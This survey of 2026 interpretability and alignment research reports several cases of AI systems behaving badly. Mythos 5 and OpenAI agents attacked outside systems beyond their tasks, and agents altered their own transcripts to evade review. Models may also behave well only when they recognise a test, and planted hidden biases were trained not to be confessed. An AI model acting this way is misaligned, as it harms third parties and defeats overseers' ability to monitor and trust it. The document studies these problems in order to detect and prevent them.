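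The descriptions also mentioned rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. An answer counted only if its descriptions mentioned rationalisation repeatedly in at least three of five attempts. Anthropic points out that in these answers the model was writing an argument that would let it continue, so "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text. For the research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but continued anyway. The researchers found no reliable signal when the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison helps, but the two groups of answers differed in content as well as in any hidden motive.

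Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own, which seems right. Natural language autoencoders can produce false statements, and "real" is an ordinary word to use when describing a working web page. Running the same analysis on exercises in a simulated network would help, since any description of the surroundings as real would be an error there.

In the system card released with Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. By contrast, in its September assessment of an actual incident, Anthropic reported no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading. These statements are compatible, because a model could represent an action as forbidden without representing its own argument as false. But the system card's general finding doesn't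 establish what happened in the incident.

Anthropic's listed methods for the September assessment don't include changing the model's internal activity, so the interpretability results are associations on the causal ladder, although the edited transcripts are interventions. To test whether a hidden representation of reality affected the model's actions, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it and see whether the attack became less or more likely.

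### Tracing unwanted answers to features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o misbehave by fine-tuning it on narrow collections of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions too. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after this training, and picked out those whose activity had risen most.

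When the researchers steered with these features, one, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. In ordinary text, it was most active on the words of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model made such answers less common.

A later OpenAI study, *Debugging Misaligned Completions with Sparse-Autoencoder Latent Attribution* (2025), removed the need for a second model. It compares good and bad answers from the same model and estimates how much each feature contributed to each answer. A standard estimate of this kind is

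$$\text{contribution}_i\approx a_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\text{answer})}{\partial a_i}$$

where *a* is the activation of feature *i* and *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. If the activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, removing the feature should lower the logarithm of the probability by about 0.6. Features that contribute much more to the bad answers than to the good ones become suspects, and the researchers then test them by steering. The test is necessary because the estimate treats the network as if it responded in a straight line, which becomes less accurate for larger changes.

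These studies examine the model's internals in more depth than the assessments of Mythos 5 did, and they identify something that developers can monitor or suppress. But Wang and colleagues knew which training data had caused the fault, could compare the model before and after that training, and could produce as many short bad answers as they liked. Those assessing Mythos 5 had none of these advantages with a run in which it took almost 1,900 actions over many hours. The features also help to explain how the model produces malicious answers, but a feature's label doesn't explain why training on bad health advice should strengthen that feature rather than one specific to medicine.

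### Looking for the origin in training

Anthropic tried to trace the biased reasoning back to training by examining production models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. Its researchers found biased reasoning in some transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks. The rate didn't rise as training went on, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its training tasks don't directly reward the behaviour.

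Järviniemi and colleagues instead suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them complete a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. The researchers describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

If training rewarded biased reasoning in the tasks Anthropic examined, such reasoning should have become more common there. Its rate stayed flat, which counts against the simplest version of AISI's hypothesis. A weaker version could still be true, in which training rewards persistence on tasks where it is harmless, and the bias appears only when a model sees strong evidence that it should stop. In that case, a search of ordinary training transcripts would find little biased reasoning. Anthropic could test this by training copies of a model with and without the suspected tasks and then giving them the same exercise.

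Anthropic has also tested a possible remedy. Adding more alignment training tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. This intervention on training shows that the tasks can reduce the measured behaviour, but it doesn't show that a lack of them caused the behaviour in Mythos 5.

### Why the later models behaved better

A disagreement about newer Claude models centres on the remedy. AISI built 100 simulated scenarios similar to its original test and measured how often models tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

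Anthropic and AISI disagree less about the reason for the improvement than XenoSpectrum's report suggests. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In September, Anthropic offered better training as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence, and warned that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues claim only that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, not that recognition caused it.

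AISI has good reason for caution. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of its willingness to misbehave, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Recognizing a test or simulation can distort results in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them because it expects no harm, while one that suspects an alignment test may hold back because it expects someone to judge its conduct. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

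AISI's figures do allow a rough check on how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose training changed nothing else, so that a newer model behaves like Mythos 5 whenever it doesn't recognise the test, and never attacks when it does. If *u* is the share of runs without recognition, then

$$u=\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}=\frac{0.3\%}{60\%}=0.5\%$$

where each *r* is an attack rate. Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. That is a demanding requirement, although the 0.3% represents a single attack in 300 runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. In Anthropic's replication of the capture-the-flag incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to 30% for the newer models. There, recognition in about five of every eight runs would be enough. So recognition could plausibly account for the whole improvement in Anthropic's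 test, but only an almost perfect ability to recognise the test could account for it in AISI's.

Transcripts can't show how often Mythos 5 recognized that it was being tested, because the model doesn't always put that awareness into words, according to Anthropic's system card. Asking it afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, because the question itself may prompt the thought. When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, although it had almost never mentioned one while working.

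The models' stated reasons for holding back are equally inconclusive. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Better training would produce this difference, but it would also appear if the newer models had recognised a test and tailored their answers to look good.

The two explanations may also overlap. Alignment training consists largely of artificial situations in which a model should resist temptation, so it could teach a model both to behave well and to recognise such situations. If so, Anthropic's training experiment can't separate the two explanations, because its evaluation was another artificial situation. Part of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of Mythos 5 as the starting point. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, attempted an attack in only 8% of AISI's runs, though many of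 those runs ended early because the model ran out of room for text.

A convincing experiment would compare two copies of a model that differ only in how much of the disputed alignment training they received, using a test that neither copy recognises as one. If the copy with more of that training still behaved better, recognising the test couldn't be the reason. Anthropic can already train such copies. Preventing recognition requires either a test that a capable model can't distinguish from real work or a way to remove the model's suspicion without changing anything else. Researchers have tried steering models to be less aware of tests, but they would also have to show that the steering doesn't make the models less cautious.

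### No list of causes and no rule for stopping

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, and it has since added one. Researchers found the momentum effect because someone thought of varying the position of a reminder. Other possible causes, such as the length of a run or the number of earlier failures, may matter just as much. Investigators now rely on experience and imagination to think of causes to check, whereas a theory of how training shapes behaviour on long tasks would give them a list.

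"Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" are also only descriptions of patterns in what the models wrote and did. They are useful because they predict which edits will change the behaviour, but they are what Craver calls filler terms, which stand in for parts of a mechanism that haven't been identified. Nobody has identified the parts of Mythos 5 that favour one reading of the evidence, or shown that the research model's bias comes from the same parts. Even if Anthropic and AISI agree on the label, one remedy may not work for both models.

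There is also no rule for deciding when such an inquiry is complete. ARC could measure how much remained unexplained in its 10-parameter network, but no comparable measure exists for a run of 1,900 actions. Anthropic's explanation in July fitted what the models had written, but it held up for about six weeks. The company has since asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. It says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary, so METR will have to decide when it has done enough.

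## Predicting what a model will do

Investigators can fit an explanation to an incident that has already happened. Prediction is a harder test because they must commit to an answer before anyone knows the outcome.

How hard it is to predict what a model will do depends on the information available. Someone predicting the effect of an internal edit has the model, the prompts and the edit. To predict the answer to a new prompt of a familiar kind, they can use the model's record on similar prompts, but that record may mislead them in unfamiliar conditions. When they predict what a planned training run will produce, the model doesn't exist yet.

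### Side effects of steering

When a developer steers a model to be more concise, its answers may also seem less expert. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such side effects before doing any steering. To test their predictions, they steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Another language model scored the replies for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20–0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

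A common way to check a steering direction for side effects is to measure its similarity to the directions for other behaviours. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, so a developer can't assume that a direction nearly at right angles to the refusal direction will leave refusal unchanged. Across all the behaviours, even the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Side effects also often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, which similarity can't capture because it is the same in both cases. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

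Their own method estimates what the edit will have become a few layers later. From unsteered text, they learn a map *T* from activity at the steering layer to activity at a later layer, and train a probe *p* for each behaviour at that later layer. In simplified form, the forecast for how steering behaviour *i* affects behaviour *j* is

$$p_j\cdot T(v_i)$$

where *v* is the steering direction. A positive number means that the model should show more of behaviour *j*. Exchanging *i* and *j* gives a different number, so the forecast can be asymmetric, as the real effects are.

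The method predicted the right direction for 68–78% of the major side effects it flagged, well above simple baselines. The size of an effect depended mainly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours change a lot whichever behaviour a developer steers. The method predicts behaviour from a model's internals but doesn't explain it, because the map summarises what the layers in between usually do to activity without identifying the parts that turn thoroughness into expressions of doubt.

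### Whether an answer will be right

The work on Canadian dollars and Turkish lira discussed earlier is the best test of whether knowing a mechanism improves prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of a Llama model's answers were correct on five tasks.

One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that other researchers have already found in the model. In the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the algorithm works out whether the first or the second name should come next. Huang and colleagues locate this variable, *V*, using sentences that the model completes correctly. For a new sentence *x*, they copy the activity at *V* into *k* of those sentences and check how often the model gives the name that the algorithm predicts:

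$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\left[N_{V\leftarrow V(x)}(b_i)=A_{V\leftarrow V(x)}(b_i)\right]$$

Here *b* is one of the sentences that receive the copied activity, *N* is the network and *A* is the algorithm. If the activity reliably produces the expected name in many different sentences, the model probably computed the variable correctly for *x*, so its answer to *x* is probably right.

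They compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, and needs no access to its internals. The other is a probe trained on activations at the last token of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, without regard to how the model solves the task. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The first number in each cell is for familiar prompts and the second for altered ones.

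| Task, and what changed | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency sign) | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name (new language) | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (distracting text added) | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
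| Following an instruction (reworded prompt) | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, knowing the mechanism helped little. The ordinary probe did better at judging answers about prices and at least as well on two of the other tasks. When the prompts changed, the probe often did only slightly better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests. Counterfactual simulation's average improvement over the earlier methods was 13.84%. The probe had probably learned signs of a correct answer that happened to appear with dollar prices.

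The advantage was small for the exam questions. These cover many subjects and share little except their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them. In one test, which used longer prompts for the instruction task, the model's confidence did better than counterfactual simulation (0.931 against 0.860).

Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the prompt in question. A user can use it to detect an untrustworthy answer before the model gives it, but a developer can't use it to identify in advance which prompts will cause problems. It requires a task with a known algorithm and a correct answer, and nobody has an algorithm for behaviour such as recognising when to stop attacking a stranger's software project.

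### Predicting a rule from familiar examples

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to predicting behaviour in advance. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string had either properly nested brackets or unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting.

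All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like these. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested incorrectly. Some models rejected these strings, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted them, as the counting rule would. A small third group classified them by the first bracket alone, a shortcut those models had not relied on for familiar strings. Tests on familiar strings couldn't have distinguished the three groups.

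On familiar strings, some attention heads treated positions differently depending on whether closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones by that point. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The presence of these heads helped predict which rule a model followed even after controlling for settings such as depth. Controlling for depth matters because models with one layer never learned to check nesting. The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

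They then tested whether the heads caused the behaviour by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. Models with another type got better at it, so those heads interfered with the rule they predicted and, like Craver's barometer, were useful only for prediction.

Huang and colleagues found instead that causal features were the most reliable, but they were predicting individual answers from one model, whereas Li and colleagues were predicting differences between models trained in almost the same way. If training tends to produce a certain head together with a certain rule, the head can indicate the rule even if it doesn't help implement it. Learning this correlation requires many similar models. A developer with one new frontier model doesn't have these, and a correlation from older models may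 not hold for the new one. A causal mechanism is then a better basis for prediction because it gives a reason to expect the behaviour to continue.

Causal tests can also be a poor guide to what a model will do in new conditions. The same ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models had backup circuits that worked only on familiar strings. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar result in language models, where ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts but the circuit was brittle when the inputs changed.

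### Searching for hidden tendencies

Developers also worry about tendencies that appear only in situations they haven't thought to test. To practise finding them, researchers plant a tendency in a model and ask auditors to discover it. Once the auditors know, for instance, that a model praises everything written by one company's staff, they can predict its answers to prompts nobody has tried.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier auditing exercises. In one, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how people score a model's answers. In the other, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't take part again.

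Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI agents as auditors. They gave each of 56 versions of a Llama model one of 14 tendencies, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted tendency.

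With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Another language model wrote many document openings, and the model under investigation continued them without the usual chat format. Two similar tools also reached more than 50%. One made the model write the user's side of a conversation. With this tool, a model trained to flatter Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed its bias in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

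The benefit of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

- On models that had learned their tendency from documents describing it, and had received the milder training against confessing, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models that had learned from example conversations, with the same training against confessing, they made almost no difference.
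- On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5–3.8 percentage points.

A sparse autoencoder helped in one case. It showed features related to AI governance, and the agent then found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But two tools that did not use the model's internals found the same bias in 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for programming competitions in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, and the agent never worked out what this meant.

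These results reflect the agent's ability as much as the tools' usefulness. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same features. The planted tendencies also came from narrow training, which may leave clearer internal traces than ordinary training does. If so, tendencies that arise from ordinary training would be harder to predict, especially with internal tools. On this evidence, a developer with limited time should try a wide variety of prompts first, but the experiments don't show that internal tools will remain much less useful.

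### When a model recognises a test

Anyone who predicts a model's behaviour from tests assumes that it will behave similarly outside them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as the newer Claude models may have done in AISI's scenarios, more tests of the same kind won't correct the error in the prediction.

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and sees no misbehaviour. A standard rule gives an upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, of about 3/*n*. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the share *u* of tests that it fails to recognise provides any evidence, so the limit becomes

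$$r\lesssim\frac{3}{nu}$$

With 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them. If it recognises 99%, only 30 tests count and the limit is about 10%. The developer usually doesn't know *u*, as with Mythos 5.

With interpretability tools, researchers can look for activity inside a model related to recognising a test, suppress it and run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that the model had originally behaved better because it recognised the tests, but suppressing the activity may also have made it less cautious in general, for instance if the same activity helps it notice suspicious requests.

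Ong and colleagues found 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour they steered. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misbehaviour they weren't prone to, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. So if a steered model misbehaves more, researchers need to check whether it would also do so in real use. One way is to steer it on prompts that nobody could mistake for a test, where removing its recognition of tests should not change its behaviour.

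### The surprise of emergent misalignment

Developers can use scaling laws to predict a planned model's loss, but they can't tell from the loss whether the model will be honest. In 2025, researchers learned how badly they could misjudge the effects of training. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues found that training a model on examples such as insecure code could make it misbehave more broadly, an effect that became known as emergent misalignment and that OpenAI later studied in GPT-4o. Training can also spread good behaviour, according to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which cites a study in which training on specific positive traits made models behave better across a variety of tests.

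OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature offered an explanation after the fact. A model learns from its original training text how malicious characters speak and act. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the toxic persona, which then affects the model's answers on every subject.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this account on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. To find where the features came from, the researchers searched a million web documents from an open training collection. The documents most closely linked to the features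 contained recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more demanding test, because the researchers had specified the subspace in advance. If fine-tuning works by strengthening a persona that already exists, blocking this subspace during fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment. Blocking it reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding activity in the persona subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. A random vector of equal strength had no such effect.

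Blocking the misalignment worked during fine-tuning, but when the researchers edited the weights afterward, it remained. In the clearest case, about 97% of the activity that carried the misalignment formed again inside the space they had cleared. An effective block during training also made the models less capable. So the persona account now predicts what some interventions on training will do. But the researchers already knew that the data were harmful, which developers usually have to find out.

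### Forecasting misalignment from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well forecasters can estimate the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will make a type of failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. The researchers trained 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some with hidden faults, and measured 16 types of failure using multiple-choice questions. They kept the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so forecasters had to predict the behaviour of stronger models trained on new data.

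Leading language models were poor at this when the researchers simply asked them. The best of them ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't only 65.3% of the time, and models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues did better by breaking the question into four numbers and combining them with a standard statistical formula:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b$$

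Here *p* is the forecast probability and the *w*s are weights learned from earlier training runs. The number *α* is how often this type of failure appeared in those runs, and *b* is how often the model already chooses the bad answer before training. The rating *γ* is a language model's score for how coherently the data push towards the failure, based on an AI agent's inspection of the dataset. *B* is the highest *γ* among the 16 failures. This method ranked the cases correctly 80.1% of the time.

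The forecast relies almost entirely on *B*, which researchers chose because of the persona account. If bad data spread their effects by strengthening a general persona, the most important factor is how strongly the data suggest a bad character, even if their subject is unrelated to the failure in question. Researchers found this explanation after the surprise, and it helped them decide what to measure before the next training run. The forecast uses none of the model's activations. Its success doesn't prove that the persona mechanism is right, because any account in which bad habits spread widely would also give a reason to measure *B*.

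The forecasts are still too weak to rely on. Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so predicting a 22% probability for every case would give an average squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. The method's error was 0.134, or 22% lower. When the researchers used its ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little sign of improvement in open-ended conversations.

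Some other methods do use the model's internals. *Concept Influence* describes work by another group, also led by a researcher named Chen, that used directions for personas to identify training examples likely to produce a particular persona. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a method that predicts hidden changes with a fraction of the compute needed for training. In one test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it forecast that the model would show a certain behaviour 23.2% of the time, and the rate after training was 63.4%. The forecast was still a useful warning, since methods that only examined the wording of the data predicted 0%. But a developer willing to accept a rate of 30% would have gone ahead with the training.

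All these forecasts concern fine-tuning on example texts. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts. A forecaster can't read those attempts beforehand, because they don't exist until training begins.

### What a risk report rests on

Developers lack reliable forecasts of this kind when they decide whether to use and release models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It considers severe misalignment across most situations very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, for four reasons. Earlier Anthropic models provide some reassurance, as do experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment. The actual training processes seem somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and the company's alignment assessment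 indicates that it is unlikely to be present.

These arguments draw on experience, experiments and tests, and they are stronger together only if they don't share a weakness. Two independent checks that each miss a problem one time in ten would both miss it one time in a hundred. If both depend on the model failing to recognise a test, they could easily miss the same problem. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Another is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

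Anthropic relies partly on safeguards, such as monitoring its models' work and restricting their access, to address misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. This is sensible because a safeguard can stop behaviour that nobody predicted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary posted on a personal blog, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

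METR reviewed this part of the case in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and call their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. The reviewers say that it removed nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

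Reviewers working on these terms can find gaps in an argument, but they can't establish whether the tests behind it gave the reported results or whether the models recognised that they were being tested. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators. With that access, an evaluator could write down what it expects a model to do, run the test itself, and publish the prediction with the result.

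## Deciding whether useful tools are enough without a theory

An evaluator who tests a model before its release can't wait for a theory of how such models work. Interpretability researchers therefore have to decide whether to spend their time trying to understand networks as fully as possible or building tools for the problems developers have now. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of research programmes, gives reasons for each. According to its entry *Reverse engineering*, people who knew a model's circuits could predict how it would act in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. According to *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), researchers can use simple methods such as steering and probing to build safety tools quickly and measure how well those tools work.

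By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved towards the second option.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to understand models completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks this vision is "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why the team spent the previous year moving away from complete reverse engineering.

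Their main example of what had gone wrong is the sparse autoencoder, which they studied for much of 2024 in the hope that it would give them a readable description of any activation. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. New designs kept improving this trade-off, but nobody could tell how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

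The team learned more by giving autoencoders a practical job, such as classifying text. An ordinary probe bases its score on all the numbers in an activation *h*, while a sparse probe uses only a small set *S* of the autoencoder's features:

$$s_{\text{ordinary}}=w\cdot h,\qquad s_{\text{sparse}}=\sum_{i\in S}c_i f_i(h)$$

Here *f* is the activation of a feature, and *w* and *c* are learned weights. An ordinary probe can rely on any accidental pattern in its training examples. The team expected a sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar text, because it uses only a few features and people can read their labels, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge. They were still useful for finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.

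Anthropic researchers had meanwhile solved a practical problem with a simpler tool, a steering vector. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When the researchers subtracted the vector to suppress the model's recognition of tests, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda counts this case among his main influences and points out that simple steering did better there than more complicated methods.

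The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for goals researchers can't measure directly. For example, if the goal is to learn how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that detection in tests where it normally occurs. Researchers should choose a task only if success would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

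Nanda, Engels and colleagues advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. They also value curiosity-driven research, but recommend setting a time limit and checking the findings with a proxy task. They don't say that ambitious work should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

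*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that pursuing a good score will crowd out understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet researchers who do so have to beat methods that skip that effort. The work that survives is then whatever raised the score, even if nobody learned how the model works. That could well happen, but the team's work in 2024 also had a score, reconstruction error, and improving it led to neither understanding nor useful tools.

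### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had previously put most of its effort into fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

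The team's two safety aims are to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues to do basic science on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction. The team still wants explanations, since identifying a root cause means making a causal claim, but it no longer prioritises a complete account of the network.

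Lindsey gives several reasons for the shift. A complete account has been difficult to achieve, while translating activations into text has proved more tractable. Safety work also needs internal evidence more than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who read only what a model writes will miss more. Incidents such as the attacks on outsiders' systems also need investigating, and the findings often depend on what the model was representing when it acted.

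Another incident shows what investigators lack without such tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR also couldn't run the main model again. Existing tools might not have helped much, since Google DeepMind's team had written that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long tasks in complex environments.

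Anthropic already runs monitors based on its activation-to-text tools, but Lindsey writes that these aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can warn of problems that other methods would miss, but finding no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

That limit falls well short of what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for in 2025. *The Urgency of Interpretability* set the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, flaws that allow jailbreaks, and a model's general strengths and weaknesses. He bet strongly that researchers would have such a tool for even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but worried that this could be too late because extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or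 2027.

Less than a month before 2027, researchers have not reached the goal. Anthropic found its four cybersecurity incidents by searching transcripts. In *AuditBench*, tools that use a model's internals gave the auditing agent at most a modest advantage. If "by 2027" includes all of that year, Anthropic has about twelve months left, and the longer bet remains open.

Researchers would also struggle to tell whether they had succeeded. To show that a tool detects most problems, they need to know how many there are, including those nobody has found. Planted problems, like those in *AuditBench*, give a known total but may be easier to detect than natural ones.

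### Why some researchers still want full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to Google DeepMind's change of course within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. The first is that different causes can produce the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model may be hiding its aims. Gao compares understanding a network to fixing a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what is wrong, which often takes many attempts. With a debugger, which shows the program's whole state as it runs, the same programmer may notice several false assumptions at once.

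His second reason is that future models will probably differ from current ones. People sometimes fix faulty software by changing settings until it works again, and then don't know what will break it next. Developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to see which changes would make it fail.

Gao also argues that ambitious work has ways to measure progress. Researchers can test a feature's description by replacing the feature's real activations with ones guessed from the description and checking whether the model still performs well. They can test a circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it. A 2022 study of how GPT-2 chooses the right name found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500 channels, and it leaves out the blocks of neurons. OpenAI's sparse networks handle behaviours of roughly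 similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

The sparse circuits also passed a harder test, in which the researchers replaced the activity outside each circuit with its average over all kinds of training text. The older test averaged only over sentences of the type under study, so the average could still carry information about the task. But Gao concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained new networks to be interpretable while the earlier team explained an existing one. He writes that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests available. His next target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

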